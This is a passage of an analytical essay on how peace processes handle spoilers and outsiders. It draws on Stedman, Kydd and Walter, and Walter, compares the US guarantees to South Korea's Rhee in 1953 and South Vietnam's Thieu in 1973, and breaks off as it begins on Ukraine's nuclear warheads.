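Coercion includes threats, the use of force and two less direct methods. In the "departing train" approach, custodians judge the spoiler's demands illegitimate and announce that the process will go ahead with or without the spoiler. A fixed date, such as an election day, makes the announcement easier to believe. The custodians may also have to protect those who take part. The other method is a threat to withdraw peacekeepers and international support, which works only if the spoiler wants them to stay. Withdrawal would also punish the parties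 that have kept their promises.

Stedman recommends inducement for limited spoilers and says that custodians must defeat or marginalise total spoilers. Greedy spoilers are harder to manage because a concession may encourage them to ask for more. He favours trying to socialise them over a longer period, with penalties available if they break the rules.

### Which response worked

Stedman tested these ideas against peace processes of the early 1990s, in most of which the United Nations was the chief custodian.

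| Case | Spoiler | Main response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozambique, 1993–94 | RENAMO, a rebel movement | Inducement: the UN met costly demands | RENAMO disarmed, stood in the election and accepted defeat |
| Angola, 1992 | UNITA, a rebel movement | Inducement: UNITA kept a role in negotiations after returning to war | The war continued and about 300,000 people died |
| Cambodia, 1992–93 | Khmer Rouge | Departing train | The election went ahead without it |
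| Cambodia, 1993 | The governing party, after it lost the election | Inducement: a share of power | It joined a coalition |
| Rwanda, 1993–94 | President Habyarimana | Coercion: a threat to withdraw peacekeepers | He gave way to some of the pressure |
| Rwanda, 1994 | The CDR, an extremist party outside the accords | Inducement: a continued role in negotiations | Genocide, with more than 800,000 dead |

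In Mozambique, RENAMO delayed its commitments and threatened to boycott the election and return to war. The UN paid to turn it from a guerrilla army into a political party. This case is the best support for the idea that an expensive side payment can end obstruction. But the case was only partly about security, since RENAMO also needed money and a political future.

The UN also tried to conciliate UNITA in Angola, and failed. Stedman argues that the outcomes differed because UNITA and RENAMO had different aims. That is plausible, but he knew what each movement eventually did, which the mediators could not. Before Mozambique's election, RENAMO's reputation was so bad that people called it the "Khmer Rouge of Africa". Anyone judging by reputation might have concluded that no concession would satisfy it.

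The two movements' circumstances also differed. UNITA could pay for more fighting by selling diamonds. RENAMO had lost much of its foreign support, and the major and regional powers involved in Mozambique broadly backed the settlement. UNITA might have behaved more like RENAMO if it had been as short of money. There are too few cases to separate the effect of a movement's aims from that of its circumstances.

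Rwanda shows the danger of dealing with outsiders one at a time. The UN's threat to leave put pressure on Habyarimana, who needed the peacekeepers, but it encouraged the CDR, which wanted them gone. Similarly, if signatories guarantee one outsider protection, its rival may feel less safe and start to obstruct an agreement it had been willing to tolerate.

The concession to Cambodia's governing party, which looked successful in 1993, led to four years of shared government. But the party kept much of its control over the army and police, so its leader, Hun Sen, could still end the arrangement. In July 1997 he removed his coalition partner by force.

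### Aims or opportunities?

Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major (2007), in *The Perils of Profiling*, argue that Stedman puts too much weight on aims. Custodians cannot observe a group's aims directly, and those aims may change with its power. A faction that asks for a few ministries while it is weak may try to take the whole government when its rivals disarm. Greenhill and Major therefore advise custodians to look at the balance of power and at what each group stands to gain or lose. Marie-Joëlle Zahar (2003) makes a related argument in *Reframing the Spoiler Debate in Peace Processes*. She asks whether a group has the means and the opportunity to use violence, and whether it would gain more from war or from peace.

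The history of the Sudan People's Liberation Army (SPLA), the main rebel army in southern Sudan, supports them. The SPLA stayed out of an agreement that the government signed with smaller southern factions in 1997, but it signed the peace agreement of 2005. *Comparing the SPLA’s Role in Sudan’s 1997 and 2005 Comprehensive Peace Agreements* (2014) attributes the change to the group's grievances and its calculation of what it stood to gain and lose. A change of leader cannot explain it, because John Garang led the SPLA throughout.

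Both agreements promised southerners a vote on their future, but the agreement of 2005 also let the SPLA keep its own army until the vote and gave the southern government a share of oil revenue. These added terms suggest that the calculation changed partly because the SPLA no longer had to rely only on Khartoum's word. In the bargaining model, the later promise was worth more partly because the SPLA had better reason to believe it.

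Stedman's theory already includes part of this objection, since it defines a greedy spoiler as one whose goals vary with cost and risk. That makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because an analyst can call a group limited when it accepts a concession and stays quiet, then call it greedy if it later asks for more. The label is useful only if the analyst applies it before seeing how the group responds.

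The two approaches disagree about what happens when power shifts. Stedman's theory suggests that a limited spoiler should stay satisfied even after the peacekeepers leave if it has received the protection it wanted. Greenhill and Major would expect some groups to make new demands then, because obstruction has become easier. Hun Sen's behaviour in 1997 fits their account, but it also fits Stedman's idea of a greedy spoiler, so it does not show which approach is right.

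In reply to critics who apply his theory too widely, Stedman points out that he uses the word "spoiler" only once there is a peace process to undermine. That requires at least two warring parties to have publicly committed themselves to a pact or signed a comprehensive agreement. Before then, a group that fights is just a combatant. This excludes groups that never had an agreement to attack, but it does not make a group's aims any easier to observe once an agreement exists.

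The two sides' advice differs less than their theories do, and E-International Relations argues that custodians could combine it. Signatories could offer the outsider protection against the danger it describes and also penalize renewed obstruction. The penalties would give signatories some protection if they have misjudged the outsider's aims, and signatories would lose little by including them if they have judged correctly.

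### What an attack tells the other side

A small group can wreck a negotiation without much military power. In Kydd and Walter's game-theoretic model (*Sabotaging the Peace*, 2002), extremists do this by exploiting the mistrust between the moderates on each side. Kydd and Walter discuss the model in connection with the Israeli–Palestinian conflict.

Suppose a government is negotiating with the moderate leaders of a rebel movement. It does not know whether they will keep an agreement, and it cannot see how hard they are trying to restrain the movement's extremists. The extremists, who oppose any deal, then carry out an attack. The government already knew the extremists were hostile, but it now learns that the moderates either could not prevent the attack or did not really try.

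If the government thinks the moderates are weak, it can believe that they tried and failed to prevent the attack, but if it thinks they are strong, it will suspect that they let the attack happen. Sabotage is therefore most likely to succeed when the side under attack believes that the other side's moderates are strong enough to control their extremists.

Let t be the government's initial confidence that the moderates are sincere, a the chance of an attack if they are sincere, and b the chance if they are not. By Bayes' rule, the government's confidence in their sincerity after an attack is ta / (ta + (1 − t)b).

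| | Strong moderates | Weak moderates |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence before (t) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Chance of an attack if sincere (a) | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Chance of an attack if insincere (b) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Confidence after an attack | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Confidence after a quiet period | 0.86 | 0.69 |

If the government needs to be at least 50 per cent confident to continue, the same attack ends talks with strong moderates but not with weak ones. The last row shows why strength is still an advantage. Strong moderates who keep the peace for a while gain more trust than weak moderates would, because they are more likely to be the cause of the quiet.

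Events in Israel in 1996 fit the model. Yasser Arafat won the Palestinian presidential election in January by a very large margin, which made him look capable of controlling his rivals. Suicide bombings followed in February and March, and in May the Israeli prime minister, Shimon Peres, lost an election to Benjamin Netanyahu, a critic of the Oslo peace process. But Peres lost by only about one percentage point, so many things other than the bombings could have decided the result.

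More recent evidence comes from a 2022 survey experiment with 1,466 people in 28 Colombian municipalities, six years after the government ratified a peace agreement with the FARC, then the country's largest rebel group. Some participants read only a news report about rising violence. Others read the same report with information about rebel commanders who had violated the agreement or about the government's failure to carry it out. A control group read none of these.

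The news report alone had no statistically significant effect on most of the attitudes measured. When the report came with information blaming rebel commanders, support for negotiating with another armed group, the ELN, fell by about 0.17 standard deviations compared with the control group. The fall was about 0.23 in former FARC territory and 0.09 elsewhere. These are modest effects on opinion, and nobody in the experiment had to decide whether to end a peace process. Still, the results are consistent with Kydd and Walter's argument that violence does more damage when people blame it on the other side's bad faith.

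Blaming the government did not help the peace agreement's supporters. People who read about the government's failures became less confident that the government was carrying out the deal and that the FARC was complying with it. The public also became less willing to negotiate with the ELN, which was not part of the 2016 agreement, because of what another group's commanders had done. An outsider asking for a guarantee may likewise face distrust that it did not cause.

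The extremists in Kydd and Walter's model want no agreement at all, so signatories could not stop them by offering a guarantee. Other violent groups want to change the terms. *Fighting over peace* (2016), a book on violence after civil-war peace agreements, discusses attempts to end an agreement separately from attempts to modify it. If an outsider that wants better terms attacks to show its power, it may convince the signatories that they cannot ignore it, but it may also convince them that it would attack again after they had made concessions.

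### How many actors have to agree?

Kıbrıs and Kıbrıs (2015), in *On the Dynamics of Extremist Violence*, point out that governments negotiate with the moderates in an armed opposition, but the fate of the agreement depends on the opposition's other significant actors. They model one such actor's decision whether to accept a deal that the moderates have signed. The model is dynamic, so the actor can turn down a deal now and still settle later. Signatories who meet a refusal therefore have to work out whether the actor is waiting for a better offer or would refuse any offer.

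David Cunningham's *Veto Players and Civil War Duration* (2006) found that civil wars lasted longer when they had more veto players, meaning actors who can block a settlement. Cunningham counted combatants as veto players if they could keep a war going on their own. He assembled monthly data on the parties to civil wars that began after the Second World War, then used duration analysis to estimate how likely an ongoing war was to end at a given point.

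He gives several reasons. Each additional veto player has its own minimum terms, so fewer settlements satisfy everyone. The strength and intentions of many opponents are harder to judge than those of one. Alliances shift, and each group has a reason to hold out and sign last. The statistics do not show which of these matters most. Long wars may also cause movements to split, which would produce some of the same correlation. Monthly data reduce this problem, because they record how many groups were fighting at each stage, but cannot eliminate it.

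In *Blocking Resolution*, Cunningham (2010) distinguished foreign states that joined a civil war with their own agenda from those that mainly supported one side's goals. Wars lasted longer when a foreign state had its own agenda. The local parties may be unable to satisfy such a state's interests. It also usually suffers less from the fighting than they do and may expect to gain little from a settlement. A guarantee to a local armed group may therefore fail if the group's patron wants something else, which matters for pairs such as Iran and Hezbollah.

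Desirée Nilsson (2008) reached a more encouraging result in *Partial Peace*. She used data on the behaviour of governments and individual rebel groups after the Cold War to examine agreements that left some groups out. She found that leaving groups out did not make the signatories less likely to keep the peace among themselves, although many people had expected an excluded group's attacks to start them fighting each other again. Her explanation is that the signatories had already taken this risk into account when they signed.

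Cunningham and Nilsson can both be right, because they measured different outcomes. An excluded group may keep part of a war going for years while the government and the groups that signed remain at peace with one another. People living where the excluded group operates would notice little improvement, but the agreement would have partly succeeded.

The safest inference from Nilsson's finding is that an outsider's resistance need not destroy an agreement when the signatories have planned for it. The finding does not show that signatories can safely exclude any group they like, because governments choose whom to leave out and are presumably more willing to sign without a group they think they can contain. Agreements that needed a powerful outsider may never have been signed without it, and would then be missing from the partial agreements.

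### Outsiders that do not use violence

Most of this evidence comes from civil wars, and Stedman counts only actors who use violence as spoilers, so his definition does not cover Russia's delay in ratifying the Kyoto Protocol or Pakistan's veto at the Conference on Disarmament. Even Rhee fits it awkwardly, since he did the most damage to the truce talks by releasing prisoners.

*Challenges to peacebuilding* (Newman and Richmond, 2006) defines spoiling more broadly, to include non-violent ways of disrupting a process. Spoilers can also be actors far from the fighting, such as foreign states, diaspora groups and multinational companies that benefit from war or from holding out. This definition covers many more of the outsiders that matter for other kinds of agreement, possibly including AI companies. But it also groups together actors with little in common, so a theory that explains massacres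 may not explain why a state hasn't ratified an agreement.

They also warn that calling someone a spoiler can be a political act. Not every peace process is fair to everyone it affects, and the label may serve the interests of a rival or an outside power. At workshops for their book, some researchers thought spoilers were easy to identify by their opposition to a peace process, while others thought the label depended on the bias of third parties. The same caution applies to calling outsiders spoilers when they ask for guarantees.

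Newman and Richmond add that some parties join negotiations with "devious objectives" unrelated to reaching a compromise. They may want time to regroup, international recognition or the material benefits of a long process. Such a party has little reason to accept a guarantee, because the delay already gives it what it wants. Outside civil war, too, a state that profits from the absence of a treaty can keep asking for new assurances without ever intending to join.

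Other parts of the theory apply less well outside civil wars. In a civil war, a group that disarms may be unable to defend itself if its enemy breaks the agreement, so its fear can be intense and reasonable. A state that stays outside a trade or technology agreement, by contrast, normally keeps its army. Many civil-war settlements also have a custodian with money and peacekeepers, whereas no outside body can coerce the strongest states. Predictions about costs and opportunities probably apply more widely than predictions about attacks and peacekeepers, but researchers have tested both mainly on armed groups.

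The predictions below are most useful if signatories write down their judgement of the outsider before they make an offer.

| Prediction | When to expect it | What signatories can check | Evidence and its weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A side guarantee satisfies the outsider | It fears a particular harm, the promise covers that harm, and it believes the promise | Whether it drops other demands in exchange for protection, and whether it accepts duties in return | Inducement worked with RENAMO, though money and a political role mattered too; the SPLA signed when it could keep its own army |
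| A side guarantee invites further demands | The outsider can still obstruct cheaply after it has been paid, or its patron wants something different | Whether its demands grow after each concession, and what obstructing again would cost it | Hun Sen's coup in 1997; Greenhill and Major on opportunity; Cunningham on foreign states with their own agendas |
| Signatories can safely leave the outsider out | They can carry out the main terms without it and have prepared for its resistance | Whether the agreement would still work if the outsider did its worst | Cambodia's election without the Khmer Rouge; Nilsson on partial agreements, although governments choose whom to exclude |
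| Neither a guarantee nor exclusion is safe | The outsider rejects any compromise and can do great harm | Whether it has ever kept a compromise, and whether anyone can restrain it | The CDR in Rwanda, a single extreme case |

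## Why did South Korea's guarantee last while South Vietnam's failed?

In 1953 and again two decades later, the United States promised to protect an ally that was resisting a truce with a communist enemy. Rhee obtained his defence treaty, which is still in force. South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, received letters from Richard Nixon promising that the United States would retaliate if North Vietnam broke the peace. North Vietnam conquered South Vietnam in April 1975, and American forces did not return to defend it.

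Rhee never signed, but Thieu held out for three months and then did, so South Vietnam was an outsider only until January 1973.

### What Rhee could disrupt

By the spring of 1953, the armistice talks at Panmunjom were close to an agreement that would leave Korea divided and Chinese troops in the North. Rhee wanted the war to end with the aggressors punished and the country unified. On 30 May he wrote to President Eisenhower asking that the Koreans at least be free to fight on alone if nobody would accept his proposals.

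General Mark Clark, who led the UN Command, sent Washington a list of the ways Rhee could cause trouble. The State Department's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion* for its 29 May meeting with the Joint Chiefs of Staff records the list. Rhee could free North Korean prisoners, take his army out of the UN Command, or stir up riots against the foreign personnel who were to supervise the truce. He could also call strikes among the Korean workers on whom the Command depended. If his troops refused to leave the demilitarised zone after an armistice, Clark saw no feasible way to make them. But if they attacked the North alone, they would probably run out of supplies within about three days, so Rhee had a much better chance of disrupting a truce than of winning a war.

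### Remove him or offer him a pact

American commanders already had a plan for a break with Rhee. *Outline Plan Everready* (Taylor, 1953) set out how the US Eighth Army could respond if South Korean troops ignored orders, acted independently or turned hostile. The possible measures ranged from talking to the Korean chief of staff, through cutting off fuel and ammunition, grounding the air force and detaining disloyal civil and military leaders, to establishing a military government in the name of the United Nations.

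At the meeting on 29 May, General Collins, the army chief of staff, saw three choices: offer Rhee a security pact, take over his government, or leave Korea. He preferred to take Rhee into custody and thought that by offering a pact the United States would openly admit that Rhee had "the whip hand". Admiral Duncan answered that a pact might well be worth giving if it would keep Rhee in line, because the alternative could be a military disaster. U. Alexis Johnson, a State Department official, added that the United States need only promise to negotiate a pact, which would take time and leave it with leverage over Rhee in the meantime.

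On 30 May, Eisenhower decided to offer South Korea a pact, according to Eddleman (1953), in *Memorandum for the Record*. He had decided against it the week before. The offer required South Korea to accept an armistice on roughly the latest terms, cooperate in carrying it out, and leave its forces under the UN Command's operational control until both governments agreed to end the arrangement. The same day, Washington told Clark it would not approve a UN military government.

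Rhee obtained the offer of a treaty by threatening to obstruct the armistice, nearly three weeks before he released the prisoners. The release therefore cannot explain the offer, though it may have gained him something else.

### The release of the prisoners

On 18 June, Rhee ordered his military police to free the anti-communist Korean prisoners, and some 25,000 left four camps. Under the armistice terms, prisoners who refused to go home were to spend months in neutral custody, where communist representatives could try to change their minds. Rhee wrote to Clark that day (*The President of the Republic of Korea (Rhee) to the Commander*), predicting a clash if Indian troops came to guard the prisoners. He said he had not told Clark beforehand because doing so would have embarrassed Clark and spoiled the plan. He also warned that he saw no alternative to withdrawing his army from Clark's command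 once the armistice was signed, which could open gaps in the front line.

Eisenhower was furious. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 150th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) reports his remark that the United States seemed to have acquired "another enemy instead of a friend". His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, was calmer. He thought Rhee was making a last desperate attempt to wreck the armistice and might give up once he saw it would fail. He also guessed that the communist side wanted the truce badly enough to overlook the missing prisoners. According to the Office of the Historian, Eisenhower then wrote to Rhee that "another arrangement" would be necessary unless Rhee accepted the UN Command's authority.

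Officials could not agree on what that arrangement would be. At another meeting with the Joint Chiefs the next day, General Hull said the United States could give in to Rhee, leave Korea or "break him", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion* for that meeting. Congressional leaders had already ruled out deposing Rhee or fighting his army. No one knew whether Korean officers would side with the Americans. On the eve of the release, the American camp commanders had all reported that the Korean guards would obey them.

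Briggs, the ambassador in Seoul, was more willing to act. In *The Ambassador in Korea (Briggs) to the Commander in Chief* of 20 June, he called Rhee sincere and, from Rhee's own point of view, patriotic, but advised Washington to be ready to use drastic measures to remove Rhee's opposition if he would not yield. He also warned that hinting at extreme measures without being able to carry them out would be ruinous.

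Washington kept hinting at withdrawal anyway. At the National Security Council on 2 July, Eisenhower suggested moving units or supplies to make the Koreans think the Americans might be leaving. He added that they "couldn't actually leave", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 152d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953). Leaving would have meant three years of fighting for nothing, and Hull had pointed out that a communist South Korea would threaten Japan.

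In the earlier bargaining model, the signatories concede no more to an outsider than they would lose by bypassing it. Bypassing Rhee meant removing him, and the losses from that would have been large but uncertain. This gave him considerable leverage, but if he demanded too much, a coup or a withdrawal would look better than his terms. The State Department's *Scope of the Coverage* concludes that Washington considered intervening against him in June and chose to negotiate.

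### What Rhee got and what he gave up

Robertson, Eisenhower's envoy, first met Rhee on 26 June. By 2 July, he had drafted what he called the final American position. The United States would negotiate a defence treaty similar to its treaty with the Philippines and help South Korea maintain about 20 army divisions. It refused to pledge to resume the war. Robertson explained that Eisenhower could not legally make that commitment because only Congress could declare war.

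| What Rhee asked for | What he obtained | What he conceded |
|---|---|---|
| A defence pact before the armistice | A promise to conclude one, which the governments signed in October 1953 | Signature and ratification could come after the truce |
| Automatic American entry into any new war | Action under American constitutional processes | He accepted the weaker wording |
| Chinese withdrawal and a unified Korea before any armistice | A political conference, which the two allies could leave together if it was fruitless after 90 days | He suspended both demands |
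| American help in resuming the war if the conference failed | Consultation about what to do next | He asked for moral and material support for his own army instead |
| A larger army | Support for about 20 divisions, with air and naval forces | His forces stayed under the UN Command |
| Immediate release of the remaining prisoners | No foreign guards in South Korea | The prisoners went to the demilitarised zone for up to three months of questioning |

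In his letter of 9 July, Rhee promised not to obstruct the truce. The State Department's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion* records what Robertson told the Joint Chiefs on his return: the United States had neither retreated from its terms of 2 July nor added to them, apart from some commitments on prisoners. Robertson had an interest in saying that he had stood firm, but the letters largely support him. Rhee's last week of resistance therefore gained him little.

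Rhee's promise also had to satisfy the communists. Robertson advised against quoting Rhee's letter at Panmunjom because they would probably leak it. On 12 July, the UN negotiator told them only that he had "received suitable assurances" from Seoul, according to a note to a telegram from Robertson (1953). The military commanders signed the armistice on 27 July. In *President Eisenhower to the President of the Republic of Korea (Rhee)*, Eisenhower (1953) thanked Rhee for agreeing not to obstruct it.

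Rhee was still making requests when Dulles visited Seoul in August to settle the treaty. The Wilson Center's *Summary Memorandum, US-ROK Mutual Defense Treaty* (1953) lists twelve further requests or points, including the number of army divisions. The two governments signed the treaty on 1 October, and the US Senate approved it in January 1954. It entered into force on 17 November 1954.

### Thieu rejects the October draft

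In October 1972, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, agreed on a draft settlement with the North Vietnamese negotiator Le Duc Tho. Kissinger then took it to Saigon, where Thieu rejected it, mainly because it let North Vietnamese troops stay in the South. The State Department's *Breakdown of Negotiations, November 1972–December 1972* gives estimates of 140,000 to 300,000 troops. Rhee had made the same complaint about Chinese troops in Korea, but they were on the far side of a front line, while the North Vietnamese already held parts of the country that Thieu was supposed to govern.

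At first Thieu's refusal worked. Nixon thought agreement between the two allies was critical, so he told Kissinger to argue for Thieu's changes when the talks resumed in November. According to HistoryNet, Saigon decided to use its opposition as leverage. Thieu sent his cousin and adviser Hoang Duc Nha to Paris with blank paper already bearing Thieu's signature and seal, so that Nha could protest to Nixon at once if Kissinger betrayed them.

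The United States also tried to make the settlement easier for Thieu to accept by rushing aircraft, tanks and artillery to South Vietnam in the last months of 1972, in an operation called Enhance Plus. The draft agreement would allow only one-for-one replacement of weapons after the ceasefire, so the more weapons South Vietnam had beforehand, the more it would be allowed to have later. The weapons would keep some of their value even if the Americans never returned.

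North Vietnam refused to accept major changes, and the talks broke down in December. Nixon ordered the bombing of Hanoi and Haiphong from 18 December. He had sent Thieu a letter the day before (Nixon, 1972, *Text of Letter from President Nixon to President Thieu*). The National Archives notes two motives in the letter. Nixon wanted to end the war quickly and to show Thieu how he would respond if the North violated an agreement.

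### Promises and pressure

Nixon combined his promises with threats. In *Letter from President Nixon to President Nguyen Van Thieu*, dated 5 January 1973, he promised that "we will respond with full force" if the North violated the settlement, but only if Thieu went along with it. He warned that refusal would gravely endanger the unity of the two countries. He also repeatedly threatened to cut off all American aid, according to Perlego's *Black April*, a history of the fall of South Vietnam. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume IX, Vietnam* explains that Nixon also hoped the bombing would remind the South Vietnamese that American protection depended on their support for the agreement.

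Later that month Nixon sent Thieu another letter. He also offered some public gestures, according to the delivery instructions, which the State Department has published. Vice President Agnew would travel to Saigon, and Nixon would say in his speech that he had consulted South Vietnam fully, but none of this committed the United States to fight.

Thieu gave way, and the parties signed the Paris accords on 27 January. His resistance had produced only minor changes to the text, and the North Vietnamese troops stayed. Unlike Rhee, Thieu had to accept the agreement formally, because Washington needed South Vietnam as a signatory. This gave him some leverage, but he depended on American aid to survive and could not credibly refuse for long.

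Fighting continued after the ceasefire in Vietnam. By the spring of 1973 there was still no ceasefire in Laos or Cambodia, and thousands of North Vietnamese troops remained there, according to the State Department's *Attempting To Implement the Accords, February 1973–December 1973*. That summer Congress prohibited spending on American combat in Indochina after 15 August. Nixon resigned a year later over the Watergate scandal. Congress approved much less military aid for South Vietnam than the administration requested. When North Vietnam captured Phuoc Long province in January 1975, the United States did not respond with force. Saigon fell on 30 April.

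### Two kinds of promise

South Korea's guarantee lasted because it had stronger backing than South Vietnam's, even though Nixon's promise to South Vietnam was more strongly worded. Nixon promised to respond with full force, while the Korean treaty committed each party to act against an attack in accordance with its constitutional processes.

| | South Korea | South Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A published treaty | Private letters from the president |
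| Approval | The Senate consented | Congress did not vote on the promise |
| Who was committed | The United States, under any president | In practice, Nixon |
| American troops | Combat forces stayed in the country | The last combat troops left by the end of March 1973 |
| What keeping the promise required | Defending a line that American troops already helped to hold | Going back to a war that the country had just left |

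*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways a government can make a threat or promise believable. It can tie its hands by ensuring that backing down later would hurt it. A public commitment does this if voters, legislators or other allies would punish a leader who broke it. Or it can sink costs by spending resources now that it cannot recover, such as by building up an army.

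A simplified calculation shows why a ratified treaty and a private letter work differently. Let W be what the guarantor gains by fighting, compared with standing aside, and let A be the penalty for breaking its promise. The guarantor fights if W + A is at least zero. Suppose war would leave it worse off by 10, so W is −10. If the penalty is 15 for breaking a ratified treaty and 3 for breaking a private letter, the guarantor fights under the treaty, where W + A is 5, but not under the letter, where W + A is −7.

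The money a guarantor has already spent can show its ally whether it intends to fight, but it does not affect the guarantor's later choice, because the money is gone either way. Suppose a government that does not intend to fight would still gain 12 if its ally believed its promise and stopped obstructing a truce. That government might spend 10 to be believed, but not 15. An ally that sees a guarantor spend 15 can therefore conclude that the promise is probably sincere.

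In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. They never bluff with either kind of signal. Nixon's letters hardly tied his hands, because the people who could have punished him for breaking the promise did not know its terms. A former South Vietnamese minister made two of the letters public only as Saigon was falling.

The United States lost aircraft, crews and much goodwill abroad in the December bombing, so Thieu could reasonably conclude that Nixon was willing to use force. But he could infer little from it about what Congress or the next president would do. Even the letter of 5 January gave Thieu a reason to worry, since Nixon wrote that Congress's recent actions had confirmed his earlier warnings. The arms deliveries were expensive too, but they could equally mean that Washington was preparing South Vietnam to fight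 alone.

Troops stationed abroad can both sink costs, because they are expensive to keep there, and tie hands, because an attack that kills them makes it much harder for their government to stand aside. South Koreans thought the troops mattered more than the treaty. The State Department's *Evaluation of Alternative Military Programs for Korea*, a later paper for the National Security Council, says that they did not consider the treaty sufficient assurance that the United States would defend them. They remembered that American troops had left shortly before the invasion of 1950 and wanted sizeable American combat forces to stay.

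### Evidence from civil wars

Barbara Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) suggests that these difficulties are common. Of the 41 civil wars it examines, fought between 1940 and 1990, only about 20 per cent ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55 per cent of wars between states. Walter attributes the difference to combatants' fear of disarming when the enemy might cheat. In her data, negotiations always succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the terms, and usually failed when none did.

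She sets three conditions for a believable guarantee. The guarantor must have its own interest in keeping the promise, must be willing and able to use enough force to punish a violation, and should be able to show its resolve, for example by stationing troops. The United States met all three in Korea. In Vietnam after March 1973, it still had the aircraft to punish the North, but its interest had weakened and its troops had gone.

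Walter's later book, *Committing to Peace* (2002), covers 72 civil wars that began between 1940 and 1992. About half led to serious negotiations, and only about a third of those produced a settlement that the parties carried out. The book again finds that outside guarantees matter, as do agreements to share power.

The correlation may overstate how much guarantees achieve, because outside powers may prefer to guarantee settlements that already look likely to hold. The sample is also only a few dozen wars, so the pattern could be coincidence. Walter's argument concerns a guarantor that protects both sides while they carry out the terms, but the United States was an ally of one side in both Korea and Vietnam. Her results therefore support the general importance of enforcement better than they explain these two cases.

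### When protection makes an ally bolder

A government that expects rescue may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Economists call this moral hazard, by analogy with an insured person who becomes careless. The United States faced an obvious danger of this in Korea, because Rhee wanted to unify the country by force and might have started a war that American soldiers would have had to finish.

Rhee recognised the concern. In the draft that Clark forwarded on 22 June 1953, he suggested that the United States should give no help if South Korea attacked a neighbour "unjustly or without cause". This would not have restrained him much, since he thought a war of unification was just. The Senate set a stricter limit when it approved the treaty, recording its understanding that the United States had to help only against an external armed attack on territory that the United States recognised as lawfully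 under South Korean control.

Washington also said what it would do if Rhee attacked first. *U.S. Courses of Action in Korea*, a National Security Council report by Lay, states that the UN Command would not support him, military supplies for the operation would stop, and all American economic aid would end immediately. These threats were credible because his army could not fight for long without American supplies.

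Eisenhower also tried to get a promise from Rhee. In November 1953 he wrote that he needed "explicit confirmation" of Rhee's cooperation, partly to answer questions from the Senate (Bowie, 1953, *Memorandum by the Director of the Policy Planning Staff (Bowie)*). American policy was to seek a formal written assurance that Rhee would never attack on his own. Rhee assured Nixon, then vice president, only that he would not act without first consulting the United States. That left him free to attack after a consultation, and the National Security Council approved new contingency plans in case he did.

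A 1954 agreement tied protection more firmly to restraint. A draft published by the State Department shows that South Korea would keep its forces under the UN Command's operational control while the Command was responsible for defending the country. In return, the United States planned up to $700 million in economic aid and direct military assistance for the 1955 fiscal year, according to another State Department telegram (1954). The two governments signed the agreement on the day the defence treaty entered into force. Yungblud argues that American control of the army and of aid, together with American troops in the country, was enough to restrain Rhee despite the concessions.

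Rhee never launched his war. The restraints probably contributed, but he may also have exaggerated his willingness to fight in order to get more aid. American planners could not safely assume he was exaggerating, so for years afterwards they kept measures ready in case he ordered an attack.

Moral hazard is harder to trace in South Vietnam. Both sides tried to take territory after the ceasefire, and Thieu had less reason to be cautious if he expected American bombers to return. But he also had strong reasons to fight for land and population regardless of what Nixon had promised.

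### Other explanations

The battlefield may explain much of the difference. The Korean armistice separated the armies along a line across a narrow peninsula. A large attack would have been easy to recognise, and American troops were there to meet it. In South Vietnam the two armies were intermingled, and the North could move men and supplies through Laos and Cambodia. It could break the agreement a little at a time, so that no single violation clearly justified a return to war. Even a ratified treaty would have been hard to enforce, which is partly why Thieu cared so much about the North Vietnamese troops in the South.

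The enemies differed too. North Vietnam's leaders had refused throughout the talks to remove their forces from the South, and they still intended to win. China and North Korea had fought for three years to a stalemate. South Korea was not invaded again, which is consistent with successful deterrence, but China and North Korea might not have attacked even without the treaty.

American politics may also explain why South Vietnam's guarantee failed. Nixon and Kissinger later said that they had meant to keep the promise but that Watergate and Congress prevented them. Watergate weakened Nixon, but opposition to the war was already broad. More than two-thirds of those voting in each house supported the ban on further combat. Some historians, including Jeffrey Kimball, doubt that Nixon intended to save South Vietnam. They argue that he wanted a "decent interval" between the American departure and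 a likely communist victory. If they are right, the letters were mainly a way to get Thieu to sign.

Domestic politics also complicates any comparison between a treaty and a letter. In 1953, Congress was sympathetic enough to Rhee to oppose his removal, and the Senate approved his treaty within months. Twenty years later, the Senate would have been very unlikely to approve a treaty requiring American forces to defend South Vietnam. The support that got the Korean treaty ratified would also have made its promise easier to keep, so ratification was partly a sign of commitment and only partly a cause of it. If Thieu had asked Nixon to submit his assurances to Congress, a refusal would have suggested that they would be worth little once Nixon left office.

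## What did outsiders to nuclear agreements obtain?

Ukraine became independent in 1991 with about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, more than Britain, France and China had combined. Its economy was collapsing and it badly needed American goodwill. But it had leverage, because the United States and Russia both wanted the warheads moved to Russia, and a major arms treaty could not take effect without Ukraine's consent. Two decades later, Israel and the Arab monarchies of the Gulf feared an agreement that would lift sanctions on Iran in exchange for limits on its nuclear programme. That agreement did not need their consent, so they had to seek influence through the US government.

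### Who controlled Ukraine's warheads?

Pifer (2011), in *The Trilateral Process*, counts 176 long-range missiles in Ukraine, able to carry 1,240 warheads, and 44 bombers armed with cruise missiles. Pifer, a former American ambassador to Ukraine, may give American diplomacy more credit than Russian or Ukrainian negotiators would.

It was never entirely clear who could fire these weapons. From April 1992 the Ukrainian defence ministry claimed "administrative control", and its officers ran the missile bases day to day. Both governments said that a launch needed orders from Russian headquarters and from the Ukrainian president. Russian officials kept warning that Ukraine was trying to gain the power to launch alone. American officials thought Ukraine might have the technical ability to do so but considered the warnings overstated. In autumn 1993 the Americans learned in a casual conversation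 that only Ukrainian troops were guarding the warheads in storage. The Russians had, however, removed the firing devices from those warheads.

To bargain with the weapons, Ukraine only had to be able to keep them on its territory, whether or not it could fire them.

### A treaty that had to wait

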